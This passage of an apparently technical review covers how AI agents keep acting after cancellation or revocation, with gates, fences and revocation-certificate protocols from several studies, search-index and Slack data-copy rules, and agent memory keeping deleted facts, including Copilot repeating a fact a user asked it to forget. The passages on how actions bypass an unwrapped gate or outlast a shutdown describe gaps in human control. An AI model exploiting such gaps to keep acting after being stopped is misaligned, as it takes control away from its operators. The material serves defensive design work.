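The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids misleading timeouts by not allowing any timeout on a synchronous tool, a restriction OpenAI's *Tools* page also states. CrewAI's timeout error arrives only after the work is over, so it is accurate, but the caller has to wait past the deadline and the action still takes place.

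Khan found no built-in time limit for a whole LangGraph run, so he imposed a deadline from outside. However, LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, says in its guide *Fault tolerance* that the framework has supported time limits on individual steps since version 1.2, though it rejects them on synchronous steps. LangChain also advises developers to move blocking work into a thread inside an asynchronous step. LangGraph would accept a timeout on that step, but the thread would presumably keep running after the timeout fired, as it did after cancellation in Khan's tests.

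Retries can make this worse. If the developer has set a retry policy, LangGraph reruns a step that times out. If the first thread is still exporting records, the second attempt could send them twice. LangChain recommends giving each external action a fixed key so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat. It also recommends treating the outcome as unknown when no reply arrives, rather than assuming that nothing happened.

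The model can also draw the wrong conclusion about an interrupted tool call. By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK tells the model that the tool timed out, so that it can try something else. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design notes on the software around a model, recommends different messages for a tool that did not run and one that did not finish. In the harness it describes, new tools and model requests stayed blocked after a stop, but ensuring that the model later received only accurate information was still an open problem.

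### What the maintainers have changed

Khan left the maintainers to decide whether each behavior is a fault or intended. The maintainers have merged a partial fix for approval pauses, but later releases still have the cancellation problem. In November, Zhan, Forough and colleagues compared the official documentation and released code of several frameworks in *Airlock* (2026). Version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they wait, but does not stop synchronous ones. LangGraph 1.2.16 stops the program that runs the agent, but a tool call may already have started. The Model Context Protocol allows the receiver of a cancellation to ignore it.

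The documentation for some frameworks outside Khan's study discloses the limitation. PraisonAI's *Async tool safety* explains that when a synchronous tool times out, the framework's wrapper returns an error and then abandons the thread. A developer who reads this at least knows to check whether the tool finished.

Running the tool in a separate process gives the framework more control, because the operating system can kill a process. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a small framework that does this for commands on its hosted service. When someone presses Stop, the framework signals the command and any programs it started to exit, then kills any still running after a short grace period. Its test starts a real process, sends the stop request and checks that the process no longer exists, rather than relying on a "cancelled" status. This would end the support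 agent's file copy at 10:00, but it would not recall a request the command had already sent to another company.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that determines whether each action may go ahead. A wrapper of about 20 lines of code around each tool sends a request to the gate, and the tool acts only if the gate returns "release". The request identifies the run and includes a key for the action that stays the same if the framework repeats the step. The gate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released the same action. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.

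After a run is cancelled, the gate works as a fence, rejecting any later operation that relies on withdrawn authority. The leftover thread can keep calculating, but the gate blocks its next request to act. The gate has its own cancel command, so the operator's stop button has to send the cancellation to both the gate and the framework. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every late action that he had reproduced in the six frameworks.

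The gate can't take back an action it has already released. Khan's design also doesn't cover reads, because he expected developers to submit only actions with lasting consequences. A company that wanted to stop an agent's reads could submit those too, with a new key for each.

The gate seems fast enough for that. In 20 customer-service conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and released all 20 of the agent's writes. A check that fast would slow the support agent's 50-millisecond reads by about 2%. The gate can also save each decision to disk before it answers, so that a crash does not erase a cancellation. In that mode it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients, but only 124 a second from a single client, which waited about 10 milliseconds for each answer. That wait would cut the support agent's reading rate by about a sixth.

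Khan formally verified the gate's decision rules. Computer-checked proofs show that, in a mathematical model, the gate never grants a release to a cancelled run or releases the same action twice, however many runs and actions there are. A separate search covered every possible order of events in small cases, the largest with about 75 million states. Khan also ran 12 million random operations through both the model and the real program and found no difference. This work exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the network, the disk or the standard code library that the gate uses.

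### When an action bypasses the gate

The repair depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool action must go through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool can bypass the gate. Khan's software includes a checker that looks for such omissions, but it can't find all of them. He also showed how to make Linux block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, so that a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of an unauthorized action. His tests used harmless local actions. A company that restricted a real tool this way would still have to provide a controlled route to its database.

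The wrapper must also refuse to act when the gate is unavailable, as a strict data store does when its token issuer is down. Khan considers this the right choice for irreversible actions, but it is harder to justify for ordinary reads.

Cancelling one run may not stop other agents that have used its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. Blocking the planner's output after the assistant had read the schedule did not reduce the number of faulty lamp commands, which stayed at 13 per run. Across their tests, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alert, so emptying the queues then would have missed almost all of them. The support agent's operator would have a similar problem if the sub-agent worked under a separate run, because SoundGate would keep releasing the sub-agent's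 actions until someone cancelled that run too.

### How often does cancelled work continue?

Nobody has measured this fault in companies' live systems. Khan's scripts deliberately created the conditions for a late action, so they prove that the fault exists but don't show how often operators will encounter it. His trials with live models measured the approval problem, not cancellation. He also could not test closed platforms that run agents on the vendor's own machines.

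Khan found 13 public user reports that matched the failures in his study, but only two concerned cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when it received the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex task ran to the end after its run had been cancelled or had timed out, although Khan's own timeout test of LlamaIndex found no late action. The 13 reports are a lower bound, since users may not notice an action after a run appears to have ended, and many companies would not report it publicly. According to the page for *runfence*, an independent package that detects leftover tasks, 25 open LangGraph issues mention cancelling, interrupting or aborting. Those issues cover many different complaints, so they show that users have trouble stopping agents but not how often a tool acts late.

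Khan ranks actions that continue after a cancellation as less serious than failures of approval, partly because each case involves only one action already in progress. But a single action on a data store can be as large as the bulk export of Cloudflare's support cases.

### The support agent's queued export

At 10:00 the operator killed the support agent's main process, which, unlike cancelling a run, also ended the threads inside it. But the export was in another program's queue. Whether it is sent depends on how far it had got and on whether the program that sends it checks the gate.

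| Where the export is at 10:00 | If the operator only cancels the run | If the operator also cancels it at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| In a worker thread that has not yet sent the file | The thread sends the file | The gate refuses the send |
| In the company's own job queue | A worker program sends the file when its turn comes | The gate refuses if the worker asks under the original run's name |
| In the outside application's queue | The application processes the file | The application processes the file |

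The middle row is the easiest to get wrong. A developer might wrap the tool that queues the export and assume this covers the whole job. The gate would then release one action, "queue the export", at 9:58 and receive no further request. Khan recommends a separate request for each step with an outside effect. Before sending the file, the worker would have to submit a new request under the name of the support agent's run instead of its own.

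The gate has no effect once the file has reached the outside application. The blog post *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes such a case, in which a third party's worker picks up the job minutes after the user has closed the conversation. The operator has to ask the outside application to cancel the job, then check the job's status there. One gate can't supply enough evidence to confirm that every provider involved has stopped.

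## Proving that withdrawn authority has ended across several systems

An operator can shut down an agent correctly and still not know whether its authority has ended. In an example from Zhu and Wang, the cancel command returns success, the authorization server revokes the token, and the agent's process exits. Before the shutdown, however, the agent had asked a provider to prepare an operation and had queued a message telling a remote worker to complete it. The queue accepted the message while the agent's authority was still valid. The shutdown doesn't affect the message, so the worker can read it later and complete the operation.

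For the support agent, the prepared operation could be an export of customer records that an outside file-transfer service holds until it receives a release message. The service would still send the file when that message arrived, even though all three of the operator's observations were true.

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, is meant to show that one grant of authority can no longer cause any new effect at the services a company has registered. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant that other permissions derive from, such as an employee's permission for the agent to use the sales database. Other grants are unaffected, so the same agent may keep working for someone else.

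### How the protocol ends a grant

A central ledger stores each grant with a version number. To retire a grant at version 4, the ledger marks that version as ended and moves the counter to 5 in a single transaction. The same transaction saves a list of every service and route that work under the grant could reach, and a list of the messages already sent under it. Saving the lists at this point prevents anyone from leaving out an inconvenient service or message later.

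From then on, the ledger refuses to create, delegate, renew or widen any permission under version 4. But programs keep the permissions they already hold, so the support agent's sub-agent could still use its token at a document store that has not yet received the change.

Each service must therefore install a fence that rejects later operations under the retired grant. As in commit-time authorization, the fence must work at the moment the service commits to an action. The service records the fence in the same ordered log as the requests it accepts, so every request falls either before or after the fence and nobody has to compare the service's clock with the ledger's. For each request it accepted under the retired grant before the fence, the service must produce a signed receipt that identifies the request, the grant and their place in the log.

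If the ledger retires the grant at 10:00:00 and the transfer service installs its fence at 10:00:05, the service can still accept the export at 10:00:03 and send the file three seconds after the grant ended. A successful result means that the operator has a complete list of what the services accepted before their fences, including anything accepted after 10:00:00, and that the services will accept nothing more under that grant. If the company also counted reads as protected actions and the support agent read 100 records in those five seconds, the data store would have to produce a receipt for each.

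Messages between services need separate treatment. The queue might check for unsent messages just after sending its last one, while the transfer service checks for new work just before that message arrives. Both would correctly report that they had nothing left to do, even though the message was still in transit.

To close this gap, the protocol gives every message a unique identifier and requires exactly one final record for it. The record must show that a service accepted the message into a particular piece of work, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired under a deadline the service enforces. Let *O* be all the "sent" records in the services' reports, *B* all the final records, and *T* the list of messages saved when the ledger retired the grant. If π extracts the message identifiers from a set of records, the reports must satisfy

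$$\pi(O) = T = \pi(B)$$

Comparing message totals would be weaker than matching individual messages, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. A service that accepts a message must also account for the work that the message started.

Finally, a coordinator combines the services' signed reports. They must all refer to the same retirement and the same saved lists, and together they must cover every service. The reports can arrive in any order. If a service sends two conflicting reports, resending one of them doesn't remove the conflict. When the evidence is complete, a verifier issues a certificate confirming that the grant's authority has ended.

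### Ended, not ended, or cannot be determined

The protocol has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the reports contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Complete evidence from every service, with every message settled | The transfer service has a fence in place and rejected the release message |
| Not ended | Evidence of work that can still act, or that acted after a fence | The release message is still in the queue |
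| Cannot be determined | Missing or conflicting evidence, but no known remaining work | The transfer service has not replied |

If the release message is still in the queue, the outcome is "not ended", even if the transfer service has not replied. The queued message is a known problem, and missing evidence elsewhere doesn't change that.

A timeout never counts as success, because a silent transfer service may have finished its work or may have lost its connection with the export still waiting. Waiting longer doesn't help rule out a lost connection. However, the operator can use an enforced expiry as evidence if the transfer service itself discards unreleased exports after 30 minutes and its clock can be trusted to within a stated margin.

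The drawback of this strictness is that a service that never comes back online can permanently prevent the operator from getting a certificate. In the meantime, Zhu and Wang let the company escalate the matter or contain the agent further, but not treat the grant as ended.

Liu and colleagues, whose AWS experiment left half the gateways unaware of a revocation, built a monitor that makes similar distinctions. They compared three rules on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The first rule accepted a stored revocation notice as proof and wrongly classed all seven other cases as complete. Requiring receipts from every gateway reduced the errors to five. The monitor also required evidence that no forbidden action had taken effect, and it made no errors. The researchers designed the cases to test the monitor, so these results don't show how often each rule would fail in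 practice, but they do suggest that receipts alone are not enough proof. The monitor also keeps a violation on record even if the missing receipt arrives later.

### When two people have authorized the same work

Suppose Ana and Ben have each authorized a shared agent to compile the same monthly refunds report. The agent starts the report under Ana's grant, and then Ana leaves the company. Stopping the agent would deprive Ben of a report he is still entitled to, but if the agent continued unchanged, it would still be using Ana's retired grant.

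Zhu and Wang's ledger records every combination of grants that would be enough for a piece of work, and which combination is in use. For this report, either Ana's grant or Ben's is enough. The ledger runs a fresh authorization check, switches the report from Ana's grant to Ben's current one in a single step, and issues a receipt. The switch can't change the job or widen its permissions. If company policy had required approval from both people, Ben's grant would not be enough and the report would have to stop.

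Work of this kind depends on knowing which agents still have another source of authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. They represent the delegations as a graph *G*, in which each link runs from the party that delegates to the agent that receives the authority. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken path connects it to a trusted starting point, and *reach*(*G*) is the set of all such agents. Withdrawing a link *e* should then affect only

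$$T(e, G) = reach(G) \setminus reach(G \setminus \{e\})$$

*T* is the set of agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. Removing Ana's link leaves the reporting agent connected through Ben, so *T* is empty.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Cancelling the agent at the end of the withdrawn link, and everything below it, would also cut off Ben's report. Following the links only inside one organization can miss agents at others. If Ana had been the only source of authority, and the reporting agent had passed some work to an auditor's agent at another firm, this method would leave the auditor's agent authorized.

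Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and then replayed withdrawals on the recorded delegations. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA always preserved that agent, while cancelling the whole branch always removed it. The method confined to one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed an organizational boundary. The workflows were controlled tests, so they don't show how often companies meet these cases. Shared steps do seem to be common, since 31 of the 47 workflow graphs the researchers extracted from 28 public LangGraph applications contained a step with more than one parent.

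Even the exact method can fail if a program handles several withdrawals separately. Suppose only Ana and Ben authorize an agent, and both leave on the same day. If the program considers each departure on its own, it finds each time that the other person still authorizes the agent, so it revokes nothing, although nobody authorizes the agent any more. In random graphs with shared agents, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested. To avoid this, the program has to remove all the withdrawn links before it recalculates, or update the graph after each withdrawal.

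VERA doesn't cover work that has already started. Its graph can show that the reporting agent is still authorized through Ben, but not that a queued message was sent under Ana's grant. Zhu and Wang's ledger would connect the message to Ana's grant and require someone to account for it. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, and it treats any one source of authority as enough, so it would need a different formula for work that requires two approvals.

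Chains of delegation become harder to follow when agents create modified copies of themselves. In their paper on such agents, Zhu and Wang propose marking a revoked ancestor in the ledger. Every descendant that depends on that ancestor loses its authority at its next checked action, even if it was offline when the ancestor was marked or starts later. It can continue only under a new grant from an independent source. Restoring a backup doesn't restore the old authority, because the ledger treats the restored version as a new agent even if its code is identical.

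### Late effects with and without a fence

Zhu and Wang tested their main protocol on 17 cases, and each produced the outcome they had specified. The most informative cases tested the fence in isolation. In these, the controlling program intervened only after a worker process had confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The worker acknowledged a cancellation, then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

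| What the controlling program did | Cases | Result of the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the work, retired the grant and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The worker had scheduled the same effect in every case, so the fence explains the difference. In two more cases, the fence still worked after the ledger restarted, and it stopped a second process that had opened the ledger before the grant ended.

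In other test cases, the result was "cannot be determined" for two services that gave insufficient evidence, and "not ended" for an unfinished task and for an unsettled message. In a case with two grants, work begun under the first grant continued under the current version of the second. In another, the work needed both grants, and the program rejected an attempt to use only one.

To test the evidence, Zhu and Wang wrote a separate checker that shared no code with the main program. It agreed with the program on all 17 traces, the records of what had happened in each case. They then corrupted traces in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the tampering. In one, they changed the order of events so that a message was sent after the grant was retired. The checker rejected all 44, so it was checking the meaning of the events as well as the fingerprints.

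None of these tests used live providers. The worker was a real process, but its effects were harmless entries in a local ledger, and labels such as "MCP" stood for types of service. The same two researchers wrote the protocol, the test cases and the checker. The results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they only weakly indicate how several companies' systems would behave during a real shutdown.

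Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to satisfy is probably complete mediation across all the companies involved, since the saved list must include every service and route that the agent's work could use. An overlooked API key, like those Drift's customers had to find themselves, could give an agent a route that the certificate doesn't cover.

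### Fences on real software

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested fences and related controls on working software, one service at a time. Zhu and Wang suggest that such evidence could supply an individual service's report.

One test used Kafka, which passes streams of records between programs. After Kafka reported that it had deleted a user's permission, a server that had not yet applied the change accepted an old request and wrote its record in all ten runs. Santos-Grueiro also paused a request that had passed its permission check before the change. The request still wrote its record when it was released after every server had applied the change.

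Santos-Grueiro's fence labels each request with the version of the permissions that allowed it. When someone revokes a permission, the fence blocks new requests under the old version and waits for earlier ones to finish before it reports success. In ten runs with the fence, no old request wrote a record after that report, and all the authorized work finished. Requests from unrelated users could continue while the fence waited.

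The fence reduced the number of records Kafka could handle per second by 19% with 32 simultaneous senders and by 15% with 128. Confirming a revocation usually took about 19 milliseconds when the servers' evidence was up to date, but about five seconds after a restart. These results cover one user and one stream of records on three fixed servers. Santos-Grueiro didn't test what happens when a company adds servers or the network splits.

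Two other systems had similar gaps. In NATS, another messaging system, an administrator can purge a queue until its counters show no stored or pending messages, but a program that had already received a message still published its result in all 30 trials. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, saved a configuration record in all 30 trials after Santos-Grueiro had deleted the permission the request relied on. The request had already passed its permission check. Waiting for the program to finish in NATS and checking the permission again in Kubernetes reduced these failures to zero.

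In each of these systems, an administrator could have seen an accurate status and drawn the wrong conclusion. The useful place for a fence is the last point where the service can still prevent the effect, which Santos-Grueiro calls the effect frontier. For the support agent's reads, that would be where the rows leave the database. A report based on an earlier point, such as when a permission is deleted, would not be enough for Zhu and Wang's certificate.

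### Services that cannot be certified

Some services offer no reliable status query, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can certify such a service from the remaining evidence.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, the transfer service has no work left from the support agent. In the second, it holds a delayed job that will send the customer records tomorrow. The service exposes the same evidence in both, so a verifier must give the same answer in both. Answering "ended" would be wrong in the second situation, so the only safe answer is "cannot be determined", even though this fails to confirm a complete shutdown in the first. Better analysis of the same evidence would not change this.

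It is unclear how many services have this problem. Santos-Grueiro tried to analyse eight operations and found enough evidence to analyse only one. The other seven lacked evidence about how a request led to its effect, which permission the work depended on, or what a successful reply meant. The aim was to check that the analysis stopped when evidence was missing, so seven out of eight is not an estimate of how often services in general lack this evidence.

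A service may also have a suitable control that its agent tool doesn't offer. GitHub can refuse to merge code that has changed since someone reviewed it, but the official GitHub MCP server that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option. In nine of 20 operations on various services, the tool version omitted, weakened or moved an important control. A company may therefore need to connect its shutdown system directly to the service instead of using the agent's tools.

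The best time to deal with an uncertifiable service is before giving an agent access to it. The support agent's company could ask the transfer service whether it can list unfinished jobs and reject those that depend on a particular grant. If it can't, the company could keep exports in its own queue until they are due to be sent. That would leave less work waiting at the outside service, though the company would still have no proof about files it had already handed over.

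### Decommissioning an agent

A company that permanently retires an agent has to end more than one grant of access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes revoking an agent's access from de-provisioning it, which means permanently removing its identity and all its entitlements. The paper warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trusted relationships after a revocation, and that someone could later exploit them. The company should remove the agent from every access list and transfer or shut down any resources it owns.

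*From Revocation to Closure*, a 2026 technical note by Moon Lee, treats decommissioning as something a company must prove with evidence. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's approach covers an agent's authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks the evidence against a written definition of closure. For the support agent, these might include its tokens, its running jobs, the export it had arranged and the settings it ran under.

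Lee's method could work together with Zhu and Wang's protocol. The protocol retires the grant, installs the fences and collects the reports, and Lee's method verifies evidence that someone else has gathered. Zhu and Wang's certificate could be part of the evidence for decommissioning, mainly under the headings of authority and commitments. It would not cover the support agent's memory summary or search index entry, because their guarantee excludes erasing information.

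## Copies in search indexes: private GitHub repositories and Slack's data terms

Many workplace assistants look for answers in a search index instead of the original data stores. A program called a crawler visits the stores at intervals and copies their text into the index. If the support agent's company revokes an employee's access to the contract store, the employee may still be able to find the contracts through the index.

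Such assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The indexing software splits each document into passages, called chunks, and stores an embedding of each one. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to the language model along with the question.

### How an index falls behind

An index has to keep up with changes to both content and permissions. If the company deletes a confidential discount from a contract, the assistant can still quote the discount until the crawler returns, because the index has the old text. If an employee moves to another team and loses access to the contract, the assistant will still show them passages from it if the index has the old list of permitted readers.

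The delay depends on how the index receives permission changes. If it updates permissions every four hours, an employee who loses access can still find the contract for up to four hours, or two on average. The contract store can shorten the delay by notifying the index whenever someone's access changes.

Glean sells an AI assistant that searches a company's applications, including Slack, a workplace messaging service. Glean's *Slack Real Time Search (RTS)* describes how the company tracks who belongs to each Slack channel, using scheduled crawls of users, channels and memberships, and notices that Slack sends when someone joins or leaves a channel. Glean gives no interval for the crawls. An administrator can measure how long an indexed product takes to reflect a loss of access by removing a test account's access to a document and repeating the same search until the document disappears.

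### Filtering before and after the search

The software can apply permissions before it retrieves anything, by labelling each chunk with the people who may read it and searching only the chunks open to the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes a drawback: a change of policy affects every chunk. If the software has split 500 contracts into 40 chunks each, removing one employee from all of them means changing 20,000 labels. Labelling the chunks with a team's name avoids most of this work, but the software then needs a current list of the team's members.

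Alternatively, the software can retrieve the best matches regardless of permissions and discard the forbidden ones before the model sees them. This is the easiest method to build and the weakest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, because the index has already released the forbidden chunks and only the filter keeps them from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG research, cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which this method exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of basic queries. That rate presumably depends on how much of the collection the user was not allowed to read, so it can't be applied to other companies' indexes. Other researchers cited in the survey moved the permission check into the database and eliminated leaks between customers' data.

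Filtering afterwards does have an advantage when someone's access has just changed. The filter can check the few chunks it is about to pass on against the current permissions instead of relying on old labels. But it may leave too few results, as *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) explains in a study of how to hide suspect documents in an index. If an assistant needs *k* chunks and retrieves α*k* to allow for rejections, it will run short when the hidden share *h* of the retrieved chunks is too large:

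$$h > 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

An assistant that needs ten chunks and retrieves 30 will have too few if more than 20 are hidden from the user. A filter inside the index avoids the shortage, but it hides a document only once the database has applied the change to the copies it searches.

A company can also keep a separate index for each group of users. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that the company must store a chunk shared by *m* groups *m* times, which also leaves more copies to remove when it withdraws the document. The running example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the three methods, with labels first, then a second filter, and separate storage for the most sensitive records. This seems the best arrangement for containment, provided the second filter checks the original store rather than the same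 labels again.

### Private repositories in Bing's cache

In February 2025 the Israeli security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could return code from GitHub repositories that their owners had made private. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how its researchers first noticed this with a repository of their own, which had briefly been public by mistake. By then GitHub returned a "not found" error to outsiders. ChatGPT, which used Microsoft's Bing search engine, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Copilot returned the contents, apparently from a copy that Bing had saved while the repository was public.

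To find out how common this was, Lasso listed organizations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024, checked which were no longer public, and searched Bing's cache for saved pages from those. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organizations, including Google, Intel and Microsoft. The data contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. Some of the repositories may have been deleted rather than made private, because GitHub gives the same error for both. Lasso described only a few tests of Copilot, so the totals measure what Bing had kept rather than what Copilot returned.

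Microsoft classified the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable. Anyone could have copied the code while it was public, and deleting Bing's copy would not have removed those copies. But Bing's copy made the code available to people who had never visited the repository. Within two weeks of Lasso's report, Microsoft removed the links to saved pages from Bing and closed the web address that served them.

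Copilot could still reach the saved data after Microsoft's fix. On 14 January 2025, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub. The repository contained a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, and Microsoft was taking legal action against the group behind it. Lasso reported no tests after that, so it is unclear whether Microsoft later deleted the copies or blocked Copilot from using them.

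Microsoft had closed the route people used but left Copilot's open, which is a failure of complete mediation. GitHub's permissions made no difference because Copilot was not reading from GitHub. Lasso advised the owners to replace or cancel any exposed keys.

### Slack's terms for outside companies

Slack, which Salesforce owns, has tried to stop other companies from making lasting copies of its customers' messages. On 29 May 2025 it changed the terms for its API, which other programs use to read its data. The new terms applied to existing apps from 30 June, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). The earlier terms (Slack, 2022) did not ban bulk export or lasting copies, though they already prohibited using the API to compete with Slack.

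Slack's (2025) current terms, in effect since 10 October 2025, forbid companies that offer apps to other organizations from exporting messages and files in bulk, except under additional agreements, for example for approved security and compliance work. These companies also may not use the data to train large language models. When they use Slack's search interface, they may not build a persistent copy, archive, index or long-term store of another organization's data. They may keep results briefly if the app needs them to function or the law requires it, but must then delete them. They need the customer's explicit permission to store any data, but the terms make no exception to the ban on lasting copies for customers who want one.

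Slack explained in October that the rules for the search interface apply only to third parties, so a customer can write its own app and build its own index. A vendor can't avoid the restrictions by giving customers a template for a "custom" app that connects to the vendor's product, because Slack treats this as commercial distribution.

Slack lets an assistant search the original messages instead of a copy. The assistant sends a query, and Slack runs the search and returns the matches. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains that an app needs a user's token to search private conversations and receives only what that user may read. The user can later withdraw consent. If someone asks a question in a public channel, Slack returns results only from public channels, so the answer doesn't reveal private messages to everyone else there.

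Google's Gemini Enterprise also sends its queries directly to Slack, according to Google Cloud's *Set up a Slack data store*. Slack uses the same design in its own enterprise search, which lets employees search other companies' applications from Slack.

### What changed for Glean

Glean used to copy Slack messages into its own index. According to its *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, Glean stopped using Slack's Discovery interface on 3 March 2026, and every customer that connects Slack must now use live search. A customer needs a written exception from Slack to keep a full index as well.

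The change made some searches worse. Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices* advises users without a full index to include names, channels and dates in their questions. Broad questions may take longer, time out or get incomplete answers. Searches of private channels and direct messages rely on keywords, so a search for "revenue" doesn't find messages that mention only "profit". Glean has also dropped its daily digests and automatic summaries of discussions, presumably because both require reading messages that nobody has asked about.

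Dust, another company that connects AI assistants to workplace data, temporarily stopped copying Slack data for new customers in July 2025. It split its app in two and worked with Slack to get an app listed on the Slack Marketplace, a directory of reviewed apps.

### Security or competition?

Slack defended the change on security grounds, arguing in *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) that bulk downloads could expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private channel membership. The delays in updating an index support this argument, as does the Drift breach, in which one vendor's poor security exposed hundreds of its customers.

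Glean told customers that the new terms were "hampering your ability to use your data" with the AI product of their choice, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) said that the terms prohibited uses that had been common and important to Slack's customers. Slack has a commercial interest in the outcome because its enterprise search competes with Glean's, and it decides which of Glean's customers get an exception.

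The security argument is a good reason to require current permissions and prompt deletion, but it doesn't clearly justify a ban that customers can't waive. A vendor could keep an index and ask Slack to confirm the user's access to each result before showing it. Slack's written exceptions suggest that it considers some indexes safe enough. Customers still have access to their own messages and can build an index themselves, but they can no longer hire any vendor they like to do it. This matters most to companies without the engineers to build one.

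### A copied index or search in place

| | Copied index | Search in place |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of revocation | At the next permission update, or at once if a filter checks the original store | At the next search, if the platform checks current permissions |
| Search quality | Can combine information from many applications and answer broad questions | Limited by the platform's own search |
| Cost | Crawling, storage and updating permissions | Waiting for each search, limits on the number of searches, and sometimes a more expensive plan |
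| Dependence on the platform | Needs the platform for updates but can answer from old copies | Stops working if the platform refuses requests |

Slack's search limits could seriously constrain AI agents. Slack allows most teams about ten live searches a minute, with occasional bursts, and larger teams more than 400. If 40 employees each asked a question at the same time and the assistant needed three searches per question, the last employee would wait 12 minutes at ten searches a minute. When Slack refuses a search because of the limit, Glean shows an error in place of the Slack results.

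An index keeps working during such an interruption, which helps legitimate users but hinders containment. An index that Slack had cut off could, like Salesloft's other agents after the Drift breach, keep answering queries from old messages under old permissions.

Search in place is the better design for private conversations, where people join and leave often and an outdated permission could do real harm. An index may be worth its risks for material that many people can read and that employees need to analyse in bulk. With search in place, the vendor still holds tokens that someone could steal. Glean stores users' tokens in each customer's own Glean deployment, which should at least make it harder to steal many companies' tokens at once.

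### What Slack can enforce

| Rule | How Slack enforces it |
|---|---|
| A live search returns only what the user may read | Technically, at each search |
| The app must not show those results to anyone without access | By contract |
| New installations of commercial apps outside the Marketplace get at most 15 messages per request, one request a minute | Technically, by refusing further requests |
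| Marketplace apps must not export messages in bulk | By contract, after a security review |
| Vendors must not keep lasting copies or train models on the data | By contract |

The limit of 15 messages a minute makes bulk copying impractical. At that rate an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages, not counting replies, which it has to request separately. A customer's own app can make at least 50 requests a minute and read up to 1,000 messages in each, so it could copy the same million in 20 minutes.

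An older version of Slack's notice said the lower limit would extend to existing installations on 3 March 2026, and Glean warned customers that their old connections would become unreliable after that day. Slack's current notice exempts existing installations, so only the terms restrict them.

The lower limit doesn't apply to Marketplace apps either. Glean's Marketplace app has permission to read channel history, and uses it to answer some questions about a particular channel. When Slack reviews an app before listing it, Slack can remove permissions the app doesn't need, but a search assistant has good reason to ask for broad ones. Once Slack has granted broad permissions, the rate limits would do little to stop the app from copying messages in bulk.

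Slack can audit an app, demand proof that it follows the rules, and take action against it if customers are at risk. These powers help once Slack has a reason to investigate. If a user withdraws consent at 10:00, Slack can refuse the next search of their private messages, but messages that the app fetched at 9:59 may still be in its temporary cache, in an answer on someone's screen, or in a summary in agent memory. The vendor has to delete the cached messages once the app no longer needs them, and Slack would probably need an audit to check that it did.

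## What agent memory keeps after revocation and deletion

Copies in agent memory are harder to find than copies in a search index. An index mostly holds the original text, which an operator can search for. A language model paraphrases most of what goes into an agent's memory, so the operator may not recognize what needs deleting.

### How one fact ends up in several places

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the loop that agent memory software follows. When a message arrives, the software uses embeddings to find related memories and gives them to a language model, along with the new message and a few recent messages. The model writes new memories, such as a fact ("Alice moved to Lyon"), an update to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software stores an embedding of each new memory so that later searches can find it. A later prompt may include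 that memory, and the model may write further memories from it.

In their example, Alice tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it writes a profile of Alice from the summary. All three still contain the code if Alice then deletes her message. The database may also keep the deleted text in unused space, and last night's backup has it too. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting a memory in mem0, an open-source memory package, writes its old text into a history table.

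Consumer assistants can also retain information after a user deletes it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes removing a fact from Microsoft Copilot's "Saved memories" and asking Copilot to forget it. Copilot later mentioned the fact because it was still in the chat history. Users of Google's Gemini can delete a single prompt, but Gemini's replies may still reveal the prompt's contents.

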